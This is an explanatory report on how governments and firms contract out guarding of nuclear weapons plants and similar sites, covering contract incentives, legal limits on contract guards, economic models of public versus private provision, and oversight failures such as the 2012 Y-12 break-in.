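# Contracting Out the Security of High-Consequence Facilities

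## What governments and firms contract out, and why security is hard to buy

High-consequence facilities are sites where theft, sabotage or intrusion could cause harm far beyond the owner's losses. Nuclear weapons plants are the clearest example, but some military bases and data centres that hold valuable AI models also qualify. Governments and firms often pay outside companies to run these sites, guard them, or both. This is the usual arrangement for nuclear weapons work in the United States. The Department of Energy, which owns the country's nuclear weapons plants and laboratories, carries out 90 percent of its mission through contracts for running whole sites, according to the DOE Office of Inspector General's *National Nuclear Security Administration’s Management and Operating Contractors Generally Classified Subcontracts* (2026).

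### Three arrangements

Under the broadest kind of contract, a company known as a management and operating contractor hires the workforce and runs an entire site day to day, while the government keeps the land, the buildings and whatever is inside them. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the agency within the Department of Energy that maintains the nuclear stockpile, awarded one such contract for two plants: Y-12 in Tennessee, which processes uranium for weapons, and Pantex in Texas, where workers assemble and take apart warheads. As first awarded, the contract required the company to supply the "personnel, equipment, material, supplies, and services" and do everything else necessary to run both plants, including guarding them. A clause headed "Limitation on Protective Force Subcontracting" restricted the company's freedom to hire another firm to provide the protective force,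 the armed guards of a sensitive site. At the time of the 2012 break-in at Y-12, by contrast, one company ran the plant and another guarded it.

Contracts of this breadth go back to the Manhattan Project, the wartime programme that built the first atomic bombs. The Army had money and land but lacked scientists, engineers and plant managers, so it hired organisations that had them. The University of California ran the Los Alamos laboratory. Tennessee Eastman, a chemical company, ran Y-12. DuPont built and ran the plutonium works at Hanford in Washington State for its costs plus a fee of one dollar. The Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency that took over in 1947, kept the practice, and the Department of Energy inherited it. The Department has also tried other arrangements, such as several contracts at one site. *Management and Operating Contracts*, a 2016 report by the Government Accountability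 Office (GAO), the audit agency of the US Congress, found that the Department had not fully analysed the lessons from these.

A customer can also buy guard services alone. The Savannah River Site in South Carolina covers 310 square miles, and the government built it in the early 1950s to make tritium and plutonium for weapons. Savannah River Nuclear Solutions runs the site under a contract that NNSA extended to September 2027 at an estimated value of $2.3 billion (Bennet 2026, *NNSA Extends Savannah River Site Contract with SRNS Through 2027*). A different company, Centerra, supplies the protective force. It won the work in January 2023 (Roberts 2023, *Centerra Wins Potential $1B Savannah River Site Security Services Contract*), and the Department of Energy's *EM Awards Savannah River Site Security Services Contract* gives a value of about $1 billion over as many as ten years.

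The Department of Energy's *Savannah River Site Paramilitary Security Services* (2023) sets out Centerra's duties. Centerra's staff guard the perimeter barricades, run the alarm centres, investigate crimes, handle dogs, fly aircraft, coordinate security for shipments and maintain a special response team, and they may use deadly force. The Department specifies the minimum posts that Centerra must fill around the clock and leaves the methods to Centerra. Centerra had to earn a satisfactory rating in a Department security survey before it could start. It must also coordinate with the other contractors on the site, including the one whose buildings it protects.

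Private owners hire guard firms too. Exelon, the power company that ran the Peach Bottom nuclear station in Pennsylvania, paid the guard company Wackenhut to protect it until 2007, when a guard filmed colleagues asleep on duty and Exelon ended the contract. In such cases the state acts as a regulator, setting the security rules and inspecting, while the owner chooses and pays the guards. Public and private operations can also share a site. *NNSA Selects Amentum for SRS AI, Energy Infra Project* (Bennet, 2026) reports that NNSA has selected the contractor Amentum for a project that would put AI computing and power generation on leased federal land at Savannah River.

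### How much of it there is

NNSA spends more than $20 billion a year on nine operating contracts, according to GAO's September 2026 review of how the agency structures them, *National Nuclear Security Administration*. About 70,000 contractor employees work under those contracts, while NNSA's own federal staff fell by 236 from a peak of 1,991 early in fiscal year 2025, according to GAO's October 2026 study of the agency's workforce, which has the same main title. That leaves one federal employee for roughly every forty contractor employees.

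The Department of Energy's cleanup office, which deals with the waste and contamination left by weapons production, depends just as heavily on contractors. It spends about 95 percent of its roughly $8 billion budget on them, according to Exchange Monitor's *GAO finds gaps in EM oversight of contractor performance*.

Guarding alone is also a large business. The Federal Protective Service, in the Department of Homeland Security, has about 13,000 contract guards at some 2,500 federal buildings. It paid almost $1.7 billion for them in fiscal year 2024, about 76 percent of its budget, according to GAO's *Federal Protective Service* (2025). Many of these buildings are offices such as Social Security and tax offices, so findings about their guards apply only partly to a weapons plant, where the guards train as a paramilitary force. The suppliers overlap, though. ExecutiveBiz's *Chenega Subsidiary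 Wins USACE Security Services Contract* names one group of sister companies with contracts at Navy installations, tax offices, an Army Corps of Engineers centre and Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory.

### The words in the contract

The *customer* is the organization that pays for the work and sets its terms, such as the government agency at Savannah River or the power company at Peach Bottom. The *contractor* is the company that does the work. A *field office* is the customer's office at or near the site, where government employees watch the contractor day to day and report their judgments to headquarters.

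Contracts differ mainly in who pays when the work costs more than expected. Under a *cost-reimbursement* contract, the customer repays the contractor's allowable costs, meaning those that the contract and procurement rules permit, and adds a fee, which is the contractor's profit. If a new threat means that a site needs fifty more guards, the customer pays their wages. Under a *time-and-materials* contract, the customer pays a set hourly rate for each kind of worker, which includes profit, and pays for materials at cost. The contractor then earns more by supplying more hours. Under a fixed-price contract, the contractor keeps whatever it does not spend, including any money it saves on training.

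An *award fee* is profit that the customer grants after judging the contractor's performance against a written plan. The calculation differs from contract to contract. Under the Savannah River guard contract, the Department of Energy repaid Centerra's actual allowable costs but paid no fee during the 60-day handover. After that, Centerra could earn an award fee on top of its costs. NNSA grades its operating contractors each year using both judgment and measurable milestones, and the amount they earn varies. Savannah River Nuclear Solutions earned about $13 million of a possible $32 million in performance-based incentives, which are payments for measurable results agreed in advance, according to Exchange Monitor's *Most NNSA primes get high performance marks for fiscal 2025*.

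A contractor whose wage bill is reimbursed gains nothing directly by leaving a post empty, but it also loses most of its reason to economise, which customers try to restore. In the Y-12 and Pantex contract, NNSA offered a share of any cost savings on top of the ordinary performance fee. The contract's estimates of the savings payments for the second, third and fourth years are $42 million to $47 million a year, against a performance fee of at most $39.9 million a year. The operator could therefore expect to earn at least as much from cutting costs, which an accountant can verify, as from NNSA's yearly evaluation of its performance. NNSA could take the money back if the savings did not last, which protects the budget but would not reveal whether a saving had weakened the guard force.

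### Why a buyer cannot easily tell what it got

Serious attacks are rare, so a year without a successful one is weak evidence that a protective force is good. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a determined group attacks a site once in fifty years on average, and that a good force would stop nine in ten such attacks while a poor one would stop half. The site would get through a given year without a successful attack 99.8 percent of the time with the good force and 99 percent of the time with the poor one. Over ten years, the figures would be about 98 percent and 90 percent. A customer that paid a fixed amount for every year without a theft would therefore pay the two companies almost the same.

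The customer also has trouble judging how much effort guards make. Contract guards at buildings under the Federal Protective Service found more than 750,000 prohibited items from 2020 through 2023, but they missed the item in about half of the agency's covert tests in those years. The number of things guards find is therefore a poor guide to what gets past them. Even a guard's presence is hard to confirm. The agency deployed a computer system in 2018 to check remotely, in real time, that a qualified guard was at each post, but GAO found six years later that the agency still relied on paper records. The guard companies train their own guards and document the training, and government staff check those records monthly. Empty posts do eventually come to light. The Social Security Administration, for example, has closed offices on 510 occasions since 2022 for lack of guards. Inattention leaves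 no such trace, and at Peach Bottom it came to light only because a guard filmed it.

More security oversight staff would help, but NNSA now has fewer of them. One field office, which GAO did not name, lost about 40 percent of the staff who oversee security, as Bureaucracy Times reported in *The National Security Exemption Was Good for Thirty-Five Hires* (2026) from GAO's October findings. *Oversight of nuclear material security cut back due to civil service reductions* (Newhouse, 2026) reported the same decline. The losses came from retirements, resignations and very little hiring, and nobody appears to have decided that the site needed less oversight.

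A contractor doesn't bear the full harm of a security failure. From the second year of the Y-12 and Pantex contract, the operator's whole performance fee depended on its evaluation, so a disastrous year could cost it $39.9 million, about 3 percent of the two plants' 2011 budget. A thief who got away with bomb-grade uranium could do far more damage than that, and to people with no connection to the company. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 deliberately widens this gap by having the government indemnify the Department of Energy's contractors against public liability for a nuclear accident, because few firms would otherwise take the work. A company that weighs only its own losses will therefore put less into security than the public would want.

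Reputation and the threat of dismissal close some of that gap, and Wackenhut did lose its contract at Peach Bottom. The threat is weaker at a weapons site, because few companies can do the work and changing operators disrupts it. Three companies bid for the Savannah River guard contract, and the incumbent won. In November 2026 NNSA extended the operating contract for Sandia National Laboratories by up to ten years, with a potential value of about $63.55 billion, without seeking other offers, according to Defense Daily's *NNSA Extends Sandia Management Contract By Up to 10 Years*.

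Much of what the customer does know comes from the contractor. The Department of Energy expects certain contractors to oversee their own performance, report problems and correct them, through what it calls a contractor assurance system. This is reasonable, since the people who run a plant learn of a broken alarm before any inspector does. But a company that reports its own failings supplies the evidence for cutting its own fee, so the customer has to judge how honest and thorough the reporting is, which has proved difficult. In August 2026 GAO recommended that the Department's cleanup office define what makes an assurance system effective, which the office had never done. *GAO Urges DOE to Address Nuclear Cleanup Contractor Oversight Recommendations* (Camden 2026) reports that the office had rated the systems of contractors at Hanford and Idaho effective despite poor performance and safety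 problems. Those contractors clean up waste, so the finding applies to guard forces only by analogy, though guard forces raise the same difficulty.

This difficulty is an example of what economists call the principal-agent problem. A principal hires an agent to act for it, but the agent has its own aims and knows things about its work that the principal does not. The principal cannot watch closely enough to be sure what it is getting, and it can pay only for what it can observe. If what it observes only loosely reflects what it wants, the agent has reason to focus on what is observed. Poor security is harder to detect than a badly built roof, which leaks at the first rain, because a guard force may go decades without facing the attack it exists to stop.

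At a large site, the problem also occurs at several levels. Congress depends on the Department, the Department on its field office, the field office on the contractor, and the contractor on its guards. Each is principal to the next and relies partly on its reports. Ending the contract removes the contractor from this chain, but an agency that employs its own guards still has to check that they are awake.

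## Choosing between contractors and a force of one's own

Employing guards directly changes who can give them orders, who pays when needs change, and who gains if standards slip. For American agencies, the law already decides part of the choice.

### What the law reserves for government

Federal agencies may not contract out "inherently governmental" functions, which the Federal Activities Inventory Reform Act of 1998 defines as those "so intimately related to the public interest" that federal employees must perform them. A 2011 policy letter from the White House's Office of Federal Procurement Policy gives examples, including commanding troops, conducting criminal investigations, and running security operations that could well turn into combat. Ordinary guarding falls outside the definition. A paramilitary force that trains to fight off a raid on a plutonium store comes close to it, but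 the Atomic Energy Act lets the Department of Energy authorise its contractors' guards to carry firearms and make arrests. The policy letter also allows only federal officials to vote on boards that evaluate contractors, so an agency cannot hire another company to decide how well its contract guards performed.

Congress has placed a stricter limit on the Department of Defense, largely barring it since late 1982 from using contract guards at bases in the United States. GAO's *Contract Security Guards* (2006) reports that legislators doubted the quality and reliability of private guards, feared that base commanders would lack control over them, and objected that they could strike. The current law, *Prohibition on contracts for performance of firefighting or security-guard functions* (10 U.S.C. 2465), makes four exceptions. Contractors may guard overseas bases where using troops would reduce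 their units' readiness. They may guard installations that the government owns and a company operates, and they may keep work that was already under contract on 24 September 1983. They may also take contracts of up to a year for work that would otherwise fall to troops who are not readily available. The ban applies only to the Department of Defense, so it does not cover the Department of Energy's weapons plants, where a failure could do more harm than at most bases.

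An Air Force procurement rule, *Prohibition on Contracting for Firefighting or Security-Guard Functions*, reserves for government personnel the security tasks that the base commander is responsible for, such as controlling who enters the base, protecting its buildings and monitoring its intrusion alarms. A unit on the base may still hire a company for extra security in its own area, as long as the unit is not responsible for the security of the whole base. Those contractors may not investigate crimes or arrest anyone. A company could therefore guard the door of a laboratory on an air base but not the gate to the base.

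Congress suspended the ban after the attacks of September 2001, when the services had to inspect every vehicle and identity card at the gate while sending troops abroad. The 2003 defence act let the Department hire contract guards if recruiting and training standards matched those for its own guards, officials supervised the contractors effectively, and security did not decline. By December 2005 the Army had contract guards at 57 installations, the Air Force at 18 and the Navy at 5.

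Congress extended the waiver several times but did not make it permanent. In 2010 the Army began converting about 2,500 contract posts at nearly 50 sites into federal jobs (Security Magazine, *U.S. Army to Hire 3,000 Security Guards*, 2010). The U.S. Army's *Second phase of security guard conversion begins in August* gives the expected loss of the waiver as one reason. In February 2013 military police and Army civilians took over the gates of Joint Base Myer-Henderson Hall, near Washington, from a contractor formerly named Wackenhut Services (LeDoux, *DA security guards to man gates*, 2013). That contractor later became Centerra, which guards Savannah River.

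The limit has since loosened again. In July 2025, the U.S. Code's exception for one-year contracts covered only firefighting, and only when the military firefighters were deployed. Representative Dale Strong of Alabama wanted it to cover guards as well, because Redstone Arsenal, an Army base in his state, has nearly 50,000 people arriving for work each day and few junior soldiers to staff its gates (Office of Rep. Dale Strong, *Strong Leads Effort to Ensure Redstone Arsenal Gate Access Remains Secure*, 2025). The base had closed gates for lack of guards, according to 256 Today's *Strong provision in defense bill would help alleviate Redstone Arsenal gate bottlenecks*. The annual defence act signed in December 2025 extended the exception to guards. Strong's *Amendment to the Rules Committee Print 119–8* (2025) had proposed more, including a permanent exemption for bases with few junior enlisted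 members and a suspension of the ban during any declared national emergency. The United States has had at least one such emergency in force continuously since 1979, so the suspension would in practice have ended the ban. Neither proposal is in the current text.

### What else a buyer weighs

Contracting may not save money, although cost is the usual argument for it. A company may pay less in wages and pensions and can cut staff quickly, but the buyer has to cover the company's profit and also pay its own staff to run the competition and oversee the work. An Army cost study of April 2005 found that Army civilian guards would cost significantly less than contract guards. The Installation Management Agency, which ran the Army's guard programme, replied that the study had left out the difficulty of hiring civilians under the Army's personnel system and the flexibility of a contract.

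That flexibility is most useful in a surge. The U.S. Air Force's *civilian guards tapped to control base gates* describes how the service hired contract guards as it prepared to lose about 5,300 soldiers who had been helping at its bases. The new guards were to do everything military gate guards did except salute officers. An in-house force can also run short of staff. The Department of Veterans Affairs employs its own police, and 58 percent of its medical facilities reported too few security staff in fiscal year 2025, according to Government Executive's *VA security personnel aren't detecting knives or booze*.

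A commander can order a soldier to another gate the same night, but moving a contract guard generally means going through the contracting officer and the company's supervisors, and a change beyond the contract's terms costs extra. Contract guards may also generally strike once their labour agreement allows it, as the guards at Pantex did for 44 days in 2007. Striking is a crime for federal employees, although air traffic controllers did so in 1981 and President Reagan dismissed more than 11,000 of them.

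Contracting moves some liability but rarely all of it. The Federal Tort Claims Act lets people sue the United States for the negligence of its employees but excludes independent contractors, so a visitor injured by a contract guard will usually have to sue the company. Under a cost-reimbursement contract, the customer may still pay for the company's insurance. A private owner of a nuclear plant remains responsible to the regulator for security, whoever employs the guards.

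### The Hart, Shleifer and Vishny model

*The Proper Scope of Government* (1997), by the economists Oliver Hart, Andrei Shleifer and Robert Vishny, sets out when a government should run a service itself. It starts from the fact that a contract cannot specify everything. A security contract can fix the number of guards at a gate and their hours, but alertness and good judgement are hard to define in terms that a court could enforce.

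Once the contract is in place, the manager who runs the service can look for two kinds of improvement. Some ideas cut costs but also lower quality somewhat. Others raise quality. Let *e* be the effort, valued in money, that the manager spends on cutting costs, and *i* the effort spent on raising quality. Cost-cutting saves c(e) and does damage worth b(e). Quality improvements are worth β(i), after the cost of making them. Society's gain is then:

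c(e) − b(e) + β(i) − e − i

Each further dollar of effort brings a smaller return than the last, so the best level of cost-cutting is where one more dollar of effort saves exactly one dollar after subtracting the damage to quality, or c′(e) − b′(e) = 1. The best level of quality improvement is where one more dollar of effort adds exactly one dollar of benefit, or β′(i) = 1.

A private operator that earns a fixed price and controls the operation can cut costs without permission. It keeps the whole saving and bears none of the damage, so it cuts costs until c′(e) = 1, which is too far. But it profits from a quality improvement only if the government agrees to pay more for it. The model assumes that they bargain and split the gain equally, so the operator stops improving quality when half of β′(i) equals 1, which is too soon.

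A public manager needs the government's approval to cut costs or improve quality, and the government considers any damage to quality before agreeing, which prevents excessive cuts. But the manager receives at most half of the net gain, and less if the government could hire someone else to carry out the idea. If λ is the share of the gain that depends on keeping this particular manager, the manager stops cutting costs where (λ/2)(c′(e) − b′(e)) = 1 and stops improving quality where (λ/2)β′(i) = 1, in both cases too soon. The private operator always has lower costs, but its quality may be higher or lower.

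An example with invented numbers shows how the better choice can change. It ignores quality improvements and assumes that *e* million dollars of effort saves 4√e million. The private operator spends $4 million of effort and saves $8 million. A public manager whom the government cannot replace, and who gets half the net gain, spends less than $1 million and saves between $2.8 million and $3.6 million in the two cases below.

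| Damage to quality per dollar of cost-cutting effort | Society's gain, private operator | Society's gain, public manager |
|---|---|---|
| 25 cents | $3.0 million | $2.6 million |
| 90 cents | $0.4 million | $1.9 million |

Contracting and an in-house force are equally good when each dollar of effort causes about 41 cents of damage. The private operator behaves the same way in both rows because it does not pay for the damage.

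In Hart, Shleifer and Vishny's model, public provision does better when cost cuts that the contract cannot rule out would do serious harm and new ideas for raising quality matter little. Corruption in procurement strengthens the case for it. Contracting does better when the contract or competition can control harmful cuts, when new ideas matter a lot, and when patronage or powerful unions are serious problems in the public service. Applying the model to prisons, they found a strong case for public operation of maximum-security ones, where much depends on how guards use force.

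Guarding a weapons plant looks similar, since a company can trim training or supervision without any visible effect until an attack. But two features of real security contracts complicate the comparison. First, the private operator in the model keeps what it saves, while a contractor whose costs the customer reimburses does not, unless the customer adds a share of savings, as NNSA did at Y-12 and Pantex. The fear of excessive cuts therefore applies most directly to fixed-price contracts. Second, in the model both sides can see quality, though neither could prove it in court, whereas a customer for security often cannot see it. A public manager will veto a harmful cut only if someone notices it, so a force of one's own also loses part of its advantage when quality is hard to see.

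### The Army's guard programme

The Army's programme after 2001 is a fair test of the theory because its contracts were fixed-price. The Army awarded the first two without competition to firms owned by Alaska Native corporations, which Congress created to settle land claims and which may receive such contracts at any value. One of the firms was a manufacturer that had never supplied a service. Before the award, a defence agency rated it "high risk", although it planned to work with an experienced guard company.

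The Army then held competitions for the work at 11 more installations and found that the resulting contracts cost about 25 percent less per contract employee, but it gave the next 37 installations to the original two firms. It awarded the work at 46 of the 57 installations without competition, in contracts worth almost $495 million. Officials told GAO that this was an easy way to get more guards, that they were pleased with the firms, and that they had too little time to hold a competition. The Army's own contracting specialists had pointed to existing competed contracts that they thought would be just as fast, and the Air Force used such contracts. In the model, a private operator always has lower costs, but the customer benefits only if competition brings down the price. This may help explain why the Army's study found its own civilians cheaper.

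Screening also failed. Contractors ran a local background check, which depended on applicants listing their past addresses and any other names truthfully, and guards could start work before a fuller national check came back, which could take more than two years. At one installation the Army found 61 guards at work who had records relating to criminal offences, about two dozen of them for felonies or domestic violence and abuse. One had an active warrant, and police arrested him on duty. At another post nobody had submitted the paperwork for national checks on any of the 128 guards hired over two years. The contractor had neglected this job until March 2004, when responsibility passed to Army officials, who said nobody had told them of the change.

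So the Army shared the blame. Its Installation Management Agency also repeatedly told installations not to use the FBI's crime database as a quick extra check, citing a 1993 policy. Agency officials argued that the system was working as intended, since it had eventually identified the guards with criminal histories. Direct hiring alone would not have sped up the national checks.

Training comes closer to what Hart, Shleifer and Vishny describe. The Army listed 19 skills, from the use of force to customer service, and let the contractors decide how to teach them. Some guards practised on moving targets in a simulator while others only heard lectures. One contractor gave recruits three attempts to pass weapons training, and another gave them as many as they needed. None of this clearly broke the contract. A contractor on a fixed price may well make more profit by using lectures instead of a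 simulator, but GAO attributed the variation to the contractors' freedom and did not show that they were trying to save money.

In 2005 investigators found that contractor staff at one installation had falsified records to certify guards who had not properly qualified with their weapons, a clear breach of contract. The contractor dismissed the supervisor and the training officer involved. When the guards took the test again, at least three failed, and the Army paid more than $7,000 for the retraining. The Army's plan for monitoring the contractors did not mention training and called for a "minimum of oversight". The Air Force and the Federal Protective Service also used contract guards but required a government official to watch the weapons test. The Army could have done the same without changing who employed the guards, and GAO recommended that it start.

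GAO chose the 11 installations it visited to include every contractor and a range of ratings, so these failures cannot be used to estimate a failure rate for all 57. They also do not show that soldiers or Army civilians would have done better. The Department of Defense told Congress that contract guards performed about as well as military guards, but its evidence was the Army's ratings of the contractors. Those ratings did not compare contractors with military guards, and they were so generous that the firms collected almost all of their award fees.

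### Owners who reconsidered

The Department of Energy considered making its guards federal employees and decided against it in 2009. GAO's *Nuclear Security* (2010) examined the question at the six sites that held the most dangerous nuclear material, where more than 2,300 contract guards worked. Each site had its own contract and union agreement, so pay, equipment and training differed. The Department had also toughened its fitness and combat standards after 2001. Older guards feared they would fail the new tests before they were old enough to retire, which contributed to the Pantex strike.

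The Department concluded that federalisation would be costly and would add little, if anything, to security. GAO thought that either a reformed contract system or a federal force could provide effective security if the Department managed it well. It also noted that, under existing law, the guards would probably not qualify for the early retirement that federal law enforcement officers receive. Federalisation would therefore have left one of their main grievances in place. The Department chose instead to standardise equipment and look for better career terms, but GAO found limited progress on the latter. The study compared policies and did not test one kind of force against the other, so the conclusion that security would hardly improve rests on the Department's judgement.

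Exelon made the opposite choice after a more public failure. In March 2007 a former Wackenhut manager wrote to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses American nuclear plants, that guards were sleeping at Peach Bottom. The Commission referred the allegation to Exelon, which found no evidence for it. Kerry Beal, a guard at the plant, then filmed colleagues asleep in the room where guards waited to respond to an attack, and a New York television station obtained the film. Exelon ended Wackenhut's contract and moved to employ its own guards, first at Peach Bottom and then across its nuclear fleet. The Commission fined Exelon, as the licence holder, $65,000.

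Peach Bottom fits the theory well, since alertness is hard to specify in a contract. Exelon's decision to employ the guards directly also shortened the chain for reporting bad news. A guard company that admits its staff are sleeping may lose the contract, while a manager inside Exelon has somewhat less to fear. But Exelon had investigated the first warning and missed the problem, and bringing the guards in-house did not ensure that it would investigate the next one more thoroughly.

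The Atomic Weapons Establishment, which designs, makes and maintains Britain's nuclear warheads, returned to public ownership in July 2021. A consortium of Lockheed Martin, Serco and Jacobs had been running it under a contract due to last until 2025. The government said that direct ownership would simplify its relationship with the establishment and make it easier to manage the deterrent. Large building projects had by then run far over budget, and taxpayers bore most of the overrun. The Ministry of Defence Police, a state force, provided armed protection at the main sites both before and after the change, whereas the United States contracted out armed protection at Savannah River.

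### Contract guards and federal police under test

Buyers most want to know which kind of force stops more intruders, and GAO's covert tests seem to offer an answer. For its 2025 review of the Federal Protective Service, GAO sent investigators into 14 federal buildings carrying in their bags a baton, pepper spray or a multi-purpose tool with a knife. The contract guards caught the item in 14 of 27 attempts. GAO reported in 2010 that guards had done worse in the Service's own earlier tests, finding the item in only 18 of 53. Guards have also stopped real attacks, including a shooting at a federal building in Dallas in 2019.

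The Department of Veterans Affairs has more than 4,300 police officers, physical security specialists and investigators, and about 800 contract guards. In 2026, GAO investigators carried a multi-purpose tool with a prohibited blade undetected into 30 of its medical facilities, Government Executive reported. In 25 of 26 tests, staff did not notice or respond to an investigator who sat in a waiting room drinking from what looked like a bottle of alcohol. Investigators also got into offices, treatment rooms and other nonpublic areas at 8 of the 16 facilities where they tried.

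The contract guards got much better results, but they worked at checkpoints where their job was to screen every visitor's belongings. Only two of the 30 medical facilities had metal detectors, and one of those was not in use. At the other, the alarm sounded and the officers did not act on it. That is the only one of the 30 knife tests that gives much evidence about the officers themselves. The rest mainly reflect the hospitals' decision to let people in without screening. The department's contract guards may also have been on duty at some of the sites.

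GAO picked the 14 federal buildings for variety, not at random, so the results do not generalise even to other buildings with contract guards. The Federal Protective Service's records do little to explain the misses. The agency attributed more than 80 percent of the cases to a "human factor", although in several of these the written account points to faulty equipment or a skipped second search. Neither set of tests involved an armed team trying to reach nuclear material, the kind of attack that guards at a weapons plant prepare for.

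A fairer comparison would keep the building, the equipment and the test the same and change only the employer. The Army came close to those conditions after 2010, when it replaced contract guards with federal guards at the same gates. It already required its monitors to try to get through the gates with false identification, and running those tests before and after the switch would have cost little. But when GAO visited in 2005, several monitors said they were not running the tests, and one explained that the guards knew him by sight.

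## Dividing responsibility among contractors

Protecting a site takes guards, equipment such as fences, sensors and cameras, and the cooperation of the people who work inside. The customer can make one company responsible for all of it or hire the guards under a separate contract.

How responsibility is divided matters because the parts of a security system work in sequence. A sensor raises an alarm, someone looks through a camera or a window to find the cause, and guards go out if the cause looks hostile. Fences and other barriers delay the intruders meanwhile. Once someone recognises the alarm as real, the guards arrive in time only if they reach the intruders before the intruders get through the remaining barriers. Any delay in recognising the alarm leaves the guards less time, because the intruders keep working through the barriers.

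### One contract or several

One argument for separate contracts is that guard firms specialize in recruiting, arming and training guards, while a plant operator answers mainly for what the plant produces. More firms can bid for a guard contract than for a contract to run an entire weapons plant, and the customer can replace a poor guard firm without disturbing production. A separate guard firm can also report problems such as a neglected fence directly to the government, without going through the plant operator responsible for them.

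The same reasoning can lead a customer to merge guard contracts across several sites. In November 2011 the Department of Energy's internal auditors suggested that this could bring economies of scale and more uniform training and equipment, and they noted the point again in *Inquiry into the Security Breach at the National Nuclear Security Administration's Y-12* (DOE Office of Inspector General, 2012). By the following summer NNSA was holding a competition for one contract to guard Y-12, Pantex and the Department's other Oak Ridge sites. *NNSA changes security contract competition, including at Y-12* (Huotari, 2012) reported that the agency expected to cut costs and improve performance. A draft of the new operating contract for Y-12 and Pantex had included the guards, but NNSA took them out under pressure from the guard firm WSI, according to ExchangeMonitor (2014).

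The argument for a single contract is that recognising an intruder takes both a sensor alarm and a guard's check, and a change that improves one can weaken the other. In a hypothetical example, sensors catch 90 percent of intruders, but false alarms have worn down the guards, who properly check only half of the alarms. The site therefore recognises 45 percent of intruders (0.9 × 0.5). The sensor company then installs more sensitive equipment, which catches 99 percent of intruders but also goes off more often for wind and animals, and the guards now properly check only 40 percent of alarms. The site recognises just under 40 percent of intruders. Under separate contracts, the sensor company can report an improvement and the guard firm can blame the equipment, even though protection is worse. A company in charge of both has more reason to notice the decline, and the customer knows whom to hold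 responsible.

A single contract also has drawbacks. Security and production compete for money within one company. A guard who thinks a sensor is useless has to persuade the employer that bought it. If the guarding goes badly, the customer cannot replace the guards' employer without ending the whole contract.

### The break-in at Y-12

Y-12 stores its bomb-grade uranium in the Highly Enriched Uranium Materials Facility, a fortified building completed in 2008. In 2012 B&W Y-12, led by the engineering firm Babcock & Wilcox, ran the plant. WSI Oak Ridge, part of the business that later became Centerra, guarded it with more than 500 officers. The plant's security budget that year was about $150 million, and it had a reputation as one of the most secure sites in the country.

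Early on 28 July 2012, three anti-nuclear activists, aged 57, 63 and 82, entered the site and cut through three fences around the uranium building. The Inspector General's staff began an inquiry within days and published preliminary results a month later, based largely on interviews with guards, alarm operators and managers.

The fences form part of a Perimeter Intrusion Detection and Assessment System, a security zone fitted with sensors and cameras. The sensors worked, and the guards knew at once that several alarms had gone off, but nobody promptly sent an officer to look. An officer at a post inside the building, next to where the three came in, checked the zone with a camera that could swivel and zoom. NNSA's procedures allowed guards to assess alarms only with fixed cameras, or with movable ones locked in position, because intruders may be able to follow a camera's movement and stay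 out of its view. Guard force officials told the inquiry that they had thought movable cameras were acceptable. The camera showed the trespassers breaching the barriers, but the officer missed them. Another officer silenced a local alarm without looking out through the gun port or the viewing glass.

False alarms help explain this. The staff who monitored the sensors had learned to ignore alarms after persistent false ones, many set off by wildlife, according to the Center for Public Integrity's *Audit shows security gaps persist at nuclear weapons complex penetrated by nun*.

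The three intruders reached the wall, splashed it with human blood, painted slogans on it and beat on it with a hammer. Guards heard the hammering but took them for maintenance workers, who they said often turned up in the dark without warning. Staff in the plant shift superintendent's office confirmed that roofers and repair crews worked early in the morning, but described an approval process that involved both contractors. The inquiry could not reconcile the two accounts.

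A single guard arrived after about 20 minutes, according to *Y-12 Drops the Ball on Security Upgrades*, an article by the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight. A colleague had sent him by mobile phone, although site directives made the encrypted radio the main channel. He stayed in his vehicle to take a call from a supervisor, and he told the inquiry that he noticed the trespassers only when they walked up and surrendered. He did not draw his weapon or keep it out of their reach, and he let them wander about and take things from their backpacks. When a supervisor arrived and told him to keep watch while the supervisor put on protective gear, he looked elsewhere. The guards then locked down the protected area and searched for other intruders.

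The three intruders were peaceful and never got inside the building, so nobody knows how an armed team would have fared. But they cut through three fences with hand tools before a guard saw them in person.

### Broken equipment and missing barriers

A fixed camera covering the place where the three broke in had been out of service for about six months. Y-12 ranked its cameras as "security significant", which allowed repairs to wait, while Pantex ranked its cameras as "critical". A higher ranking might not have led to a faster repair, though. The Department of Energy required work on critical equipment to begin within 24 hours, but NNSA had replaced the Department's security directives with its own policies, which set no repair times. A senior official of the operating contractor told the inquiry that critical repairs were due within five to ten days, but then acknowledged that the company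 treated this as a goal.

The periodic tests were also inadequate because testers checked only that a device was sending a signal, not that all of its functions worked. One function had failed, and neither the security staff nor the maintenance staff knew how long ago. The inquiry concluded that if it had worked, the guards would probably have detected the trespassers as soon as they entered the zone.

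When equipment breaks, a site relies on a compensatory measure, a temporary substitute such as sending a guard to look. At Y-12 these substitutes removed the urgency of making repairs. One federal official told the inquiry that the site could weigh risk against cost and never repair a device, making the substitute permanent. Federal officials also believed they could not press for repairs while a substitute was in place.

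The substitutes were weaker than they appeared. Nobody told guards at the start of a shift which equipment was broken, and they often found out when they tried to use it, so a guard might not know he was standing in for a camera. Contractor and federal managers received a daily list of all degraded equipment, but none of them worked out whether several outages together had left one area exposed.

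Earlier decisions had removed some of the delays to intruders that might have made up for the guards' slow response. Before the uranium building was completed, NNSA dropped plans for an additional barrier around it. One official defended the decision by citing the building's strength, while others blamed the budget. Other parts of Y-12's protected area had such barriers, and the inquiry thought one around the uranium building might have slowed or even prevented the intrusion. In December 2011, NNSA told Y-12 to plan for a smaller security budget. WSI ended its nightly interior patrols, reduced its roving patrols and later announced that it would eliminate 70 guard jobs, but it cancelled those job cuts after the break-in.

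NNSA's headquarters justified the smaller security budget mainly by citing a smaller site and better technology. But the operator had not hired more maintenance workers, so those who repaired the old equipment also had to install the new system. As a result, the repair backlog grew while Y-12 was cutting patrols and relying on the equipment instead.

### Two companies and one alarm system

B&W Y-12 was responsible for managing overall security at the Y-12 National Security Complex, including the sensors, the cameras and the testing of both, but its contract excluded the guards. WSI supplied and trained the guards under its own contract with NNSA. The DOE Office of Inspector General concluded that this arrangement had impeded integrated management of security and appeared to have led to conflicting priorities.

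The guard and operating contractors had failed to work together before. The DOE Office of Inspector General's *Concerns With Security Barriers at the Y-12 National Security Complex* (2006) reported that 90 new concrete barriers had firing openings too small for the sights on the guards' weapons. The guard contractor had information that could have corrected the specification before construction but did not pass it to the operating contractor.

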